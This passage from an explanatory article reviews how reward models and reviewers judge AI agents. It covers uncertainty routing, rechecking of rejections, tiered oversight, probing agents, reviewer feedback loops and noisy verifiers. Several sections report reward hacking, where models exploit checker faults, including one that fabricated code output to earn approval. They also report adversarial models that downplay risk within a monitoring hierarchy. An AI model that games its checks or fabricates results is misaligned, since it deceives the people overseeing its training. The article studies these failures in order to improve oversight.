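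The benefit for the trained model is less certain. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the model trained without a judge won 28.1% of its comparisons. The win rate was 29.8% when uncertainty routing sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge, and 28.5% when random routing sent 17.5%. When random routing sent 6.4%, the win rate was 26.5%, worse than with no judge. A few calls to a more accurate judge are unlikely to make the model worse, so differences of a point or two between these training runs may be noise.

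### What a threshold can guarantee

A developer who wants to limit the error rate among unreviewed verdicts, and not just stay within a review budget, can use a labelled sample to set the confidence threshold. Suppose at most 1% of the verdicts that skip review may be wrong. The developer draws verdicts at random, checks which are right, and looks at those above a proposed threshold. If there are 300 of these and all are right, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because an error rate of 1% would produce 300 right verdicts only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

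Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient would undermine this, since one might pass the test by luck. A simple remedy is to start with the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step, and stop at the first one that fails.

The guarantee assumes that the labels are right and that later cases resemble the sample. The second assumption is hard to meet for a reward model used in training, because the agent tends to shift towards behaviour that the model misjudges. The guarantee also applies only to the average across all unreviewed verdicts. An error rate of 1% could mean that the specialist is almost always right but misjudges every payment in one app.

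### Rechecking only the rejections

One-sided review makes most sense when the first evaluator errs mostly in one direction, as rule-based checkers of mathematics answers do. The audit mentioned earlier, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers turned out to be right, comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from the routing experiment. The checker, Prime Verifier, compares a model's final answer with a reference answer. It often rejected right answers when one of the two contained ordinary words, or when they differed in formatting or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

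These false rejects slow training. In the method Xu and colleagues used, a model attempts each question eight times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. An attempt's advantage depends on how far its reward is above or below the average of the eight. If two attempts are right and the checker accepts only those two, they get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If the checker rejects all eight, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every attempt on 50% of the questions, while larger language models labeled every attempt wrong on 35%.

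TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks an answer only after Prime Verifier has rejected it. It reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns "True" or "False". If it returns "True", the answer gets its reward. This reverses the usual roles, since a set of rules judges first and a small tuned model reviews. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV on 159,000 examples, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. It added only 6% overhead to training.

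They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, each with and without TinyV. TinyV raised average accuracy over four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check, where accuracy rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three tests, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +4.8 points. The training questions all came from a pool on which Prime Verifier had made false rejects, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions.

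TinyV reviews only the answers that the rules reject, so it can remove false rejects but not false accepts. It can also add false accepts. About 139,000 of the 226,000 rejections in the audit were correct. If a reviewer reversed 5% of those, it would approve about 7,000 wrong answers. This would still be worthwhile if it also restored most of the 87,000 correct answers that the rules had rejected, at least until the model in training learned to exploit the reviewer's errors.

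Rechecking only rejections also depends on the rules making few false accepts, which is plausible for a checker that requires a match with a reference answer. That condition doesn't hold for Honor's specialist, whose errors on hard cases are probably mostly false accepts. Rechecking only its rejections would miss false accepts like the cinema booking.

### Letting the lower tier ask for a review

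A system can let the first evaluator ask for help instead of relying on a computed uncertainty score. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, TAO, for judging the safety of medical requests. Language models in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist work in up to three tiers. Each model that reads a case returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and a flag that is set to 1 to request a higher tier. The models in a tier can also discuss the case and set a joint flag.

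If one model in a tier flags a case, that is enough to request escalation, even if the other models disagree. The higher tier can then accept the case or send it back with feedback. In the experiments, the second tier accepted 85.0% of the requests it received and the third tier accepted 70.1%. Refusals save work, but they can also cause errors to be missed, because a lower tier may be right to request escalation and still have to settle the case. The acceptance rates don't show how often a refusal was right. At the end, a separate model reads all the opinions and writes the final assessment, so the highest tier's opinion isn't automatically final.

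With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, TAO scored higher than ten other arrangements on all five of Kim and colleagues' tests. Its clearest leads were on triage decisions (62.0% against 57.1% for the next best) and answers to difficult medical prompts (64.6% against 60.6%). Its leads on two other tests, 0.7 and 1.1 points, were smaller than the reported spread of its own results. With two other models, TAO fell behind on a medical ethics test. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it cost about six times as much per case as a single call and took 19 seconds instead of 4.

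#### What the higher tiers contributed

The lower tiers mattered most. When Kim and colleagues removed the models of one tier at a time, safety fell most without the first tier and least without the third. That comparison favours the first tier, because removing it took out three models, while removing the third took out only one. But a second test supported the same conclusion. Putting the strongest model in the first tier and the weakest in the third was about as safe as using the strongest model in every tier, while the opposite order was less safe.

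This goes against the natural plan of screening cases with a cheap model and saving the expensive one for the cases it escalates. The likely reason is that a danger the first tier fails to flag never reaches the other tiers. In another test, the researchers added models instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as the number of these models grew, but less than in two rival systems.

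None of these tests separates the errors that higher tiers corrected from the ones they introduced. A newer version of the work reports that the hierarchy absorbs up to 24% of individual models' errors and overrules less than 8.4% of correct models. If we read these limits as a catch rate and a wrong-overrule rate, their ratio is about 2.9, and review would fix more errors than it introduces only where the first judgements are wrong more than 26% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, since the two figures may not come from the same cases.

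A small trial with doctors gave a better ratio of corrections to new errors. On 20 triage cases, TAO was right 8 times alone and 12 times with doctors' feedback, which corrected four wrong answers and made no right answer wrong. But eight right answers are too few to show that doctors rarely overrule correct ones.

Unexpectedly, TAO tended to request human review when the last model to handle the case was more confident. The models had rated most cases with a confidence above 0.90 as high or critical risk, so the requests seem to have depended on the stakes. A phone system could copy this by sending every payment for review, however confident the specialist is. The review would then cover some confident errors that uncertainty routing misses, provided that the system can recognise payments.

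### Errors the specialist is sure of

Uncertainty routing fails when the specialist is wrong about something familiar. Honor's training labels could easily produce such errors, because they can mark the phone's back command as wrong even when it works as well as the on-screen arrow. A specialist trained on these labels will confidently reject back commands, and an unfamiliarity score like u would be low because similar cases are common in the training data.

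Suppose that a specialist gives 10,000 verdicts and that the system sends those with a confidence below 80% to the reviewer (the figures are invented):

| Verdicts | Number | Wrong | Specialist's confidence | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1,500 | 450 | Below 80% | Yes |
| Rejected back commands | 500 | 500 | 99% | No |
| Other confident verdicts | 8,000 | 80 | 99% | No |

With the same rates as before, the reviewer catches 225 of the 450 uncertain errors and overrules about 53 correct verdicts. The records of these reviews look excellent, but they include none of the 500 back commands, which now outnumber the errors the reviewer saw. Raising the threshold to 95% would send the reviewer more verdicts, but still no back commands. The 8,500 unreviewed verdicts contain 580 errors, while developers who trusted the specialist's confidence would expect about 85.

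A random sample of the unreviewed verdicts exposes the problem quickly. If people check 200 of them, they should find about 2 errors if the specialist's confidence is justified. They will actually find about 14, of which about 12 are rejected back commands, so the cause will be obvious as well. Even a small sample would probably raise the alarm. If a share s of the unreviewed verdicts has a particular fault, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

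1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Back commands make up 5.9% of the unreviewed verdicts, so 50 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. About 3,000 checks are needed for the same chance of finding a fault that occurs in one verdict per thousand.

The person checking the sample has to judge whether the action works, not whether it matches the reference. Honor's labelling software would mark all 500 rejections as correct, because it applies the same rule that caused them.

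Sending the sample to the reviewer instead of to people is cheaper, but developers would learn much less from it. With a catch rate of 50% and a wrong-overrule rate of 5%, the reviewer would reverse about 16 of the 200 verdicts. If the specialist's confidence were justified, the reviewer would still reverse about 11, and a difference of five could easily be due to chance. Having people read only the reversals is a sensible compromise. About six of the 16 would be back commands, which is enough to show the pattern unless the reviewer also marks back commands as wrong. Developers could then send every rejected back command to the reviewer, whatever the specialist's confidence, until they have corrected the labels and retrained the specialist.

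## What lets a general model see a specialist's error

Sending the right verdicts to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can tell which are wrong. GPT-4o judges phone actions less accurately than Honor's specialist at every level of difficulty, so rereading the same screenshots is unlikely to help it. A reviewer has a better chance when it has evidence that the specialist lacked or didn't use. Suppose an agent has to save a new contact, and the recording ends with a tap on "Save". The app may have stored the contact, or it may have rejected the phone number without showing an error. The last screenshot can't settle which happened, but even a fairly weak model could find out by opening the contact list.

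Such evidence can come from details in the instruction or history that the specialist overlooked, such as the date in the cinema booking. It can also come from written knowledge, such as notes on how an app works, or from new observations by the reviewer or a tool of things outside the record.

### Written knowledge, and whether it gives away the answer

At Honor, Li and colleagues gave written knowledge to the specialist rather than to the reviewer. What they call explicit operational knowledge is a set of structured notes on which actions depend on which others, and which paths through an app are valid. The table compares its effect with that of adding the reviewer, in percentages of steps judged correctly:

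| Test cases | Specialist alone | With the reviewer | With the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.1 | 93.6 | 97.7 |
| Moderate | 97.3 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| Hard | 66.7 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| Hard, unseen apps | 63.0 | 65.5 | 96.5 |

On hard cases, adding the notes raised accuracy by 29.4 percentage points, while adding the reviewer raised it by 1.3. The specialist alone made 333 errors per 1,000 hard cases, compared with 320 with the reviewer and 39 with the notes.

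Li and colleagues don't explain who or what produced the notes that led to this large gain, or from which material. Their one example is a task to find a charging station for electric cars in Gaode Maps, a Chinese navigation app. The notes give the full solution: launch the app, open the search bar, swipe the panel of functions and select "Charging Station". A specialist with these notes doesn't have to understand the app, because it can compare the agent's action with the next step and reject any action that doesn't match.

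If someone wrote the notes from a manual, or by exploring the apps without seeing the test tasks, developers could do the same for new apps and expect a similar gain. If the notes came from the annotated recordings that also supplied the test labels, the specialist was in effect given the answers. This second possibility is hard to dismiss for two reasons. First, the specialist did as well on hard cases in unseen apps as in familiar ones, so the notes must have covered apps missing from its training data, and the test recordings are an obvious source for those notes. Second, a specialist that understood the apps would accept some of the valid but unusual actions that Honor's labels mark as wrong, which would lower its agreement with the labels. Its agreement was 96.1%, so it rarely did this. Either such actions are rare among the hard cases, or the notes steered the specialist towards the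 recorded route.

A developer could check whether the specialist is following the list in its notes by using tasks that have two working solutions. If the notes list only one and the specialist rejects the other, it is following the list.

The comparison with the reviewer is also uneven, because GPT-4o never saw the notes. Li and colleagues would have to test GPT-4o with the notes to separate the value of the knowledge from the value of a second model. If the notes are sound, it makes sense to give them to the specialist first, since that prevents errors a reviewer might miss. But when both models read the same notes, a mistake in them can mislead both, much as an incomplete record of internet standards misled every judge in an earlier experiment.

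### Sending a specialist to look

Fresh observations don't have this weakness, because they come from the device itself after the agent has acted. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, built a reward system for phone agents in which a general model decides what to look for and a specialist agent goes and looks. It judges whole tasks after the working agent has finished:

1. The general model, or reasoner, reads the user's instruction and works out what should be true if the task succeeded. It then writes a short probing task. For "Take one photo", the probing task is to find the most recent photo in the gallery.
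2. The specialist agent carries out the probing task on the phone, starting where the working agent stopped.
3. The specialist agent summarises the working agent's recording and its own observations as short claims, and lists the steps that support each one.
4. The reasoner discards irrelevant claims, including any about changes that the specialist agent made by accident. It compares the rest and rules that the task succeeded or failed.

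Unlike Honor's specialist, this one gives no verdict for the reasoner to defer to. But the reasoner reads the claims instead of the screenshots, so a false claim could mislead it.

The arrangement works because the probing tasks, which only require the agent to look at something, are easier than the original tasks, which require it to do something. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the specialist agent V-Droid completed 66.7% of the probing tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7 steps. On AndroidLab, another set, the completion rates were 65.9% and 27.5%. About a third of the probing tasks still failed on both sets.

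An observation can also make up for missing knowledge. In one case an agent had to turn on Bluetooth and tapped "Pair new device", which switches Bluetooth on automatically. A general model that read the recording didn't know this and misjudged the attempt. Checking the Bluetooth setting gives the right answer without that knowledge.

Across three working agents, ProRe was right about 93.7% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for the best method that only read the recordings. Dai and colleagues also added its parts one at a time. All figures are percentages of attempts:

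| Version | Right | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 88.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Probes from one standard question | 89.5 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Probing tasks written by the reasoner | 91.4 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Claims in place of raw observations | 93.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Repeated probing | 94.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The first probes removed two thirds of the false accepts but more than doubled the false rejects, so accuracy hardly changed. False rejects probably rose because a probe that gets lost finds no sign of success, and the reasoner treats that as evidence of failure. Accuracy rose further only when the reasoner's questions improved and it received the results in a form it could evaluate. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 116 attempts, the number of tasks in AndroidWorld, so the whole gain from the first row to the last is about seven attempts.

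New evidence didn't make up for a weak reasoner. With GPT-4o in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the version with claims was right 85.0% of the time, less often than the version that only read the recording. Accuracy also fell, from 93.1% to 90.5%, when an agent built on GPT-5 replaced V-Droid as the specialist, although the two agents complete a similar share of tasks on their own. V-Droid also appears to have made the attempts being checked in this test. If so, it was checking its own work, and it may fail to find the same pages both times.

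Probing costs about 6 cents per task, while the methods that only read recordings cost between 1 and 2 cents.

### Learning what to check and when to stop

ProRe's reasoner gets instructions and examples but no training in how to choose a probe. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriCUA* that this choice has to be learned, because nobody can tell how useful a check is until they have run it.

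VeriCUA trains its checker but not its probe. The checker reads the task and the recording, writes three to five conditions for success, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It stops with a verdict of failure if any condition is violated, or success if all are satisfied. Otherwise it sends the unresolved conditions to the probe, an agent that inspects the computer and reports back with screenshots. The checker can use the probe twice, for up to 15 steps each time.

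One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as the checker, asked for a slide-by-slide comparison, and the probe kept scrolling without determining whether every slide had notes. The trained checker told the probe to look for a slide with no notes, and it found one, which proved that the task had failed. In another case, the probe had to check whether a setting called Presenter Console was off. It needed two steps when the trained checker named the menu that contains the setting. Without the menu's name, it took nine steps and never found the setting. In this case, the checker's knowledge of the program made the new observation possible.

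#### The price of a probe

The checker first learned from about 1,270 examples in which a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, had reached the right verdict. It then practised on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, with these rewards:

| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An unresolved or unreadable answer cost a full point.

These numbers imply a threshold for asking. Let p be the probability that the checker's verdict is right if it stops now, and p′ the probability that it will be right after a probe. Stopping earns on average

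p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.7 = 1.7p − 0.7,

and probing earns

p′ × 0.7 − (1 − p′) × 0.3 = p′ − 0.3.

Probing is worthwhile when p is below 82% if a probe always reveals the truth, or below 76% if the verdict after a probe is right only 90% of the time. These thresholds leave out unresolved answers. This resembles routing by uncertainty, but the checker also has to learn which questions raise p′, the chance that the verdict after a probe is right.

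#### Results, and what the average hides

Wang and colleagues compared the checkers' verdicts with the results of programs that test whether each task succeeded. The figures are percentages of agreement:

| Checker | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.9 | 74.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
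| 4-billion-parameter model, prompted | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| The same model, trained | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| 1-billion-parameter model, prompted | 52.3 | 58.8 | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| The same model, trained | 77.1 | 75.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |

On average, GPT-5.4 did no better than a prompted model with 4 billion parameters, and adding two worked examples to its prompt raised its average by only 0.6 points. The trained 4-billion-parameter checker beat GPT-5.4 with those examples by 5.4 points, and its probes used 48% to 60% fewer tokens (the units of text and image that a model processes). Wang and colleagues conclude that checking strategy matters more than model size.

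The trained model's advantage is less general than the average suggests. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 beat the prompted 4-billion-parameter model by 8 points and matched the version trained on such tasks. GPT-5.4's average is low because it did badly on phone tasks. Size also mattered a great deal among the small prompted models, whose average rose from 50.5% at 1 billion parameters to 62.2% at 2 billion and 69.6% at 4 billion. The phone and web tests contain only 100 recordings each, so the trained model's 3.5-point lead over Kimi-K2.6 on phone tasks could be chance.

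The best evidence that fresh observations help comes from running the same trained checker with and without probes. On desktop tasks, it agreed with the test programs 74.1% of the time when it couldn't probe and 82.0% when it could probe twice, with most of the gain coming from the first probe. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a checker that can't probe can still answer "uncertain", which never matches the true outcome, whereas a forced guess would sometimes be right.

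Probe size made no clear difference to agreement, which stayed between 82.0% and 82.7% with probes of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. ProRe was more sensitive to the choice of specialist agent, but Dai and colleagues swapped agents of quite different designs, while Wang and colleagues used probes of three sizes from one family.

VeriCUA's checker is still instructed to defer to the probe, accepting its marks by default and changing one only if a screenshot clearly contradicts it. This stops the checker from discarding good evidence, but it also means a mistaken mark will usually stand.

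Wang and colleagues also used the trained checker's verdicts to train another agent. Within four attempts per task, that agent solved 47.1% of 280 tasks, up from 43.9% before training, a gain of nine tasks. When trained with the untrained checker's verdicts, it reached 45.7%. During this training, the trained checker requested a probe less often than the untrained one (4.3% of cases versus 5.7%), yet its verdicts matched the true outcomes more often (81.4% versus 77.8%). Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore probably came from reading the recordings better.

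Both ProRe and VeriCUA inspect the device after the agent has finished, which suits selecting training data. A reviewer that has to approve a payment beforehand can only inspect what already exists, such as the contents of the basket or the recipient's name, and can't check whether the money arrived.

### A wider view of the same recording

Even a recording that contains the decisive evidence can mislead a judge. If an agent takes twenty sensible steps and one fatal one, a judge that reads them all at once may give too much weight to the twenty. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, call this evidence dilution, and they divide the judging among four roles to counter it:

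- The selector picks the steps on which success depends, called milestones, and states what each should have achieved.
- The verifier compares the screens before and after each milestone and decides whether the step achieved it.
- The reviewer looks for missing milestones, lenient standards and weak evidence. It can send the list back for more work until it has no objections or the system reaches a limit on rounds.
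- The judge reads the recording, the milestones and the reviewer's objections, and gives the verdict.

This reviewer acts before there is a verdict. In the cinema booking case, it could have flagged that no milestone covered the date.

The test set has 1,409 recordings from phones, computers and websites, of which 700 show successful attempts. With the general model Qwen3-VL-235B in every role, OS-Themis judged 88.0% of the recordings correctly. The same model scored 79.6% when it judged from the last two screenshots. The gap reflects both OS-Themis's wider view of each attempt and its many more calls to the model. The next table shows the results when Li, Wu and colleagues removed one role at a time. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the system accepted.

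| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four roles | 88.0 | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| Without the reviewer | 86.9 | 85.7 | 88.4 |
| Without the selector | 83.3 | 79.7 | 88.9 |
| Without the verifier | 81.9 | 77.2 | 90.1 |
| Without the judge | 52.5 | 89.7 | 5.0 |

The reviewer raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, but it cut false accepts from about 103 to 45 and increased false rejects from about 81 to 124 (counts calculated from the percentages). Under the penalties Honor uses to train its specialist, the total penalty would fall by about 30%.

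Li, Wu and colleagues prefer this mix because, like Honor's team, they consider false accepts the more harmful error in training. Their mathematics gives weaker support for using the reviewer than the rise in precision suggests. In their simplified model of training, the push towards good behaviour is proportional to the recall minus the share of failed attempts that the system accepts. That difference is about 0.74 without the reviewer and 0.76 with it. When they told the reviewer to give advice instead of looking for flaws, the difference was also about 0.76, with fewer false rejects and more false accepts.

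The selector contributed more. Without it, the verifier checked every step, and accuracy fell by 4.7 points even though the judge received more information. Extra information seems to help only if something picks out the parts that matter. The version without a judge accepted an attempt only if every milestone had passed. It rejected 95% of the successful attempts, because agents often fail at a step and then recover. Verdicts on single steps are a poor guide to whether a task succeeded, so a reviewer that considers the whole task has something to add.

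### Finding an error and fixing it

Court judgments can test careful reading without probes because each one contains the facts, the reasoning and the sentence. For *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments and altered some to contain an error. They replaced a charge with a similar one or left one out, set a prison term that was outside the legal limits or ignored relevant circumstances, or set a fine outside the permitted range.

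They scored three abilities separately. In detection, a model decides whether a judgment contains an error. In classification, it decides whether the error concerns the charge, the prison term or the fine. In correction, the model is told the type of error and has to supply the right charge, term or fine. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the 14 models that they tested:

| Model | Detection | Detection, balanced | Classification | Correction |
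|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3 | 84.2 | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0 | 89.8 | 94.8 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 | 76.9 | 71.1 | 55.7 |
| Farui-Plus (tuned for law) | 48.1 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 52.7 |
| LawLLM-7B (tuned for law) | 26.3 | 53.8 | 39.9 | 31.3 |

The balanced column averages a model's accuracy on sound judgments and its accuracy on faulty ones. It is the fairer measure because the published averages are consistent with a test in which about four in five judgments have the same right answer. A model that always gave that answer would score almost as high as GPT-4o on plain detection.

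The strongest general models found most of the errors and nearly always identified the type, but they were much worse at correcting the errors. GPT-5.1 named the type correctly in 89.4% of cases but gave the right correction in only 50.9%, even though it was told the type. Some of this gap comes from the task, since a prison term has many more possible values than a yes-or-no answer. The scoring may also reject other lawful sentences if it accepts only the original one. The detection scores may overstate how well the models would do in real use, because errors that researchers insert could be easier to spot than errors that judges make.

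The two law models did worse than every general model at detection and classification. LawLLM-7B gave the rarer answer for nearly every judgment. It is small, but Qwen3-8B is about the same size and did far better. Two models are too few to show that legal tuning makes a model worse at finding errors, but nothing in these results suggests that domain training alone produces a good reviewer.

This suggests trusting the reviewer's objections to the specialist's output more than the replacements it proposes. If GPT-4o objected to the cinema booking because of the date, Honor's system could return that objection to the specialist and ask for a new correction. The specialist handles the app's screens better, and the objection would give it the fact it had missed.

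## Training on the reviewer's rulings

In MagicGUI-RMS, the reviewer's rulings also become training data. The agent and the specialist both learn from them, including from the wrong ones.

### Two feedback loops

The agent learns to imitate the actions the reviewer selects. The specialist trains on the cases where the reviewer overruled it, which are treated as high-priority examples. Li and colleagues want the specialist to pick up some of the reviewer's broader judgement while keeping its own knowledge of apps. The reviewer, GPT-4o, stays the same throughout.

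Li and colleagues ran two rounds. In each round the agent carried out 2,154 tasks, the two models judged its actions, and the results went into the two training sets. The figures are percentages of successful steps:

| | Agent, all apps | Specialist, all apps | Agent, unseen apps | Specialist, unseen apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 74.1 | 73.6 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| After round 1 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
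| After round 2 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.7 |

The agent gained 4.5 points, which removed about a sixth of its errors. Its starting score equals its exact-match score on Honor's annotated steps, so "success" probably means matching the human reference action. That is a sensible measure because the reviewer does not influence the reference.

The meaning of success is less clear for the specialist because Li and colleagues don't define it. Its success rate of 73.6% is far below the 93% to 97% it scored on easy and moderate verdicts. The rate stays within about half a point of the agent's, so it may measure how often the specialist itself picks the reference action.

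The ablation removed the reviewer when testing the accuracy of verdicts, but not when training the agent, so we don't know how much of the gain came from review. The specialist could have selected the training actions by itself, keeping each action it accepted and substituting its correction for each one it rejected. Its verdicts were nearly as accurate on hard cases as those it produced with the reviewer, and more accurate on moderate ones, so it might well have produced most of the improvement without review. A training run with only the specialist would settle this. Training the agent on its own unfiltered actions would show how much of the gain came from the extra training.

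### How a wrong overrule becomes a label

In the example of the alarm that only a long press deletes, the specialist rejects the tap and the reviewer wrongly restores it. The tap enters the agent's training set as the right action, and the case enters the specialist's training set as an example of a mistaken rejection. If the specialist learns from this example, it will accept the tap next time and the reviewer will agree. Both models then share the reviewer's error, and their records no longer contain a disagreement that could expose it.

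The share of the specialist's new examples that are false in this way follows from its error rate e, the catch rate c and the wrong-overrule rate w:

false share = (1 − e)·w / [(1 − e)·w + e·c].

Suppose that the reviewer catches 30% of wrong verdicts and wrongly overrules 2% of right ones. Per 1,000 verdicts, this gives:

| Specialist's error rate | Catches | Wrong overrules | False share of the new examples |
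|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 100 | 13 | 12% |
| 10% | 30 | 18 | 38% |
| 5% | 15 | 19 | 56% |
| 2% | 6 | 20 | 77% |

As the specialist improves, the same reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more right verdicts to overrule. The ratio of false examples to true ones is

[(1 − e) / e] × (w / c),

and the first factor grows without limit as e approaches zero. False examples become the majority once e falls below w / (c + w), or 6.25% here, which is also the break-even point for accuracy. A loop that works well will therefore eventually start to undo its own work, unless the reviewer improves too.

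Honor's moderate cases may already be past that point. Even in the best case the ablation allows (27 catches and 39 wrong overrules per 1,000 verdicts), 59% of the reversals were wrong according to Honor's labels. On hard cases, fewer than half of the reversals were wrong.

These mistakes harm the agent's training set much less, because it also includes the many steps on which the two models agreed. At an error rate of 10%, the 18 wrong overrules affect 1.8% of the verdicts behind the agent's data but 38% of the specialist's new examples. Li and colleagues say they further trained the specialist on the disagreement cases, but not whether they mixed in any of its original training data, which would have diluted the mistakes.

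The calculation holds c and w fixed, but c may fall in practice. The loop removes the errors that the reviewer can detect and leaves the rest. A better agent may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without reference answers, recognised 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If c falls, the false share rises faster than the table shows.

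Developers can avoid most of this harm by having people check the disagreement cases before the specialist trains on them. At an error rate of 5%, that means checking 34 cases per 1,000 verdicts. Developers would also learn from these checks how many reversals were wrong, and so when to stop the loop.

### How much random error training tolerates

Some false examples are unavoidable, but training can tolerate many errors if they are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. The model attempted each problem several times and was rewarded for the tests each attempt passed. At a chosen rate, they reversed every test result for all attempts at a problem.

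Without corruption, the model scored 89.0% on validation problems late in training. With 20% corruption it stayed within 1 point of that score, and with 30% it lost about 2 points. At 40% and above it did much worse. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a safe threshold, because the test had 90 validation problems and the margin of error at 20% corruption runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

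The arithmetic of the training method explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all the results for a problem turns each attempt's advantage over the others, A, into −A. If this happens at random with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A.

At p = 20%, the average is 60% of its normal size but still points the right way. (The actual training method limits the size of each update, so the formula is only approximate.)

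For random errors in general, Gupta and Joshi give the factor

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate.

Learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J reaches zero, and reverses when J is negative. The type of error also matters at a given J. In one cited experiment, at a J of 0.3, a model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors. This supports Honor's heavier penalty for false accepts. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

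How the errors are spread also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual attempts instead of whole groups, 10% corruption lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. These errors change which attempt looks better than another, and the model learns from those comparisons.

These experiments used reinforcement learning, while Honor's agent imitates selected actions, so the percentages don't translate directly into a safe share of false examples. A bigger difference is that a reviewer's mistakes aren't random. GPT-4o stays the same from round to round, so it would probably restore the tap on the alarm every time it reviewed that case.

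### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

Random errors favour no particular behaviour, so an agent can't learn anything from them. A systematic error rewards or punishes the same behaviour each time, so the agent's policy shifts in response. The error rate can then change during training, even though the checker doesn't.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how specific faults in a checker affect what a model learns. The task was to add decimal numbers, where a program can always determine the right answer. When the checker rejected right answers that used a common format, the model dropped the format and then learned almost as well as usual, so systematic false rejects mostly delayed learning.

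Systematic false accepts did lasting damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the sums correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code it could not run, followed by a made-up result.

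The checker's error rate before training did not predict this. A fault that affects very few of the model's early answers looks harmless, but the error rate rises once the model learns to trigger the fault. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the model already used the word and how much it gained from it. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time, because it gained too little.

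Wrongly rejecting a phone agent's back commands is the milder error. An agent trained on those rejections would learn to use the on-screen arrow, which works just as well. Approving every plausible confirm button is more dangerous, because the agent could earn approval without comparing dates.

Persistent false accepts do not always lead to this kind of exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks whose standard tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. For comparison, Zhang trained the same models with a stricter set of about 105 tests per task. In the main experiment, the standard tests overstated the model's success during training by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the standard tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the one trained with the stricter set, and the margin of error made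 a loss above 0.75 points unlikely.

The wrong programs that earned rewards were mostly mistakes the model already made before training, and they didn't become more common. Each gap in the tests let through particular wrong programs on a particular task, so the model probably had no general habit to learn. Zhang limits the result to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps.

Zhang also predicted where the false accepts would occur. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted those that passed the standard tests but failed the stricter ones. The counts had a correlation of 0.80 with where false rewards later appeared. Developers of a phone agent could do something similar by having people check a sample of accepted actions from each app before the first round of training.

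### Training against a language-model judge

A language model that judges free text may have weaknesses that apply to almost any request, whereas a fixed set of tests has a limited number of gaps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yale and Meta, looked for the effects of such weaknesses. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. They then used reinforcement learning to train three language models to get high scores from the smaller judges, and had the reference judge score the results.

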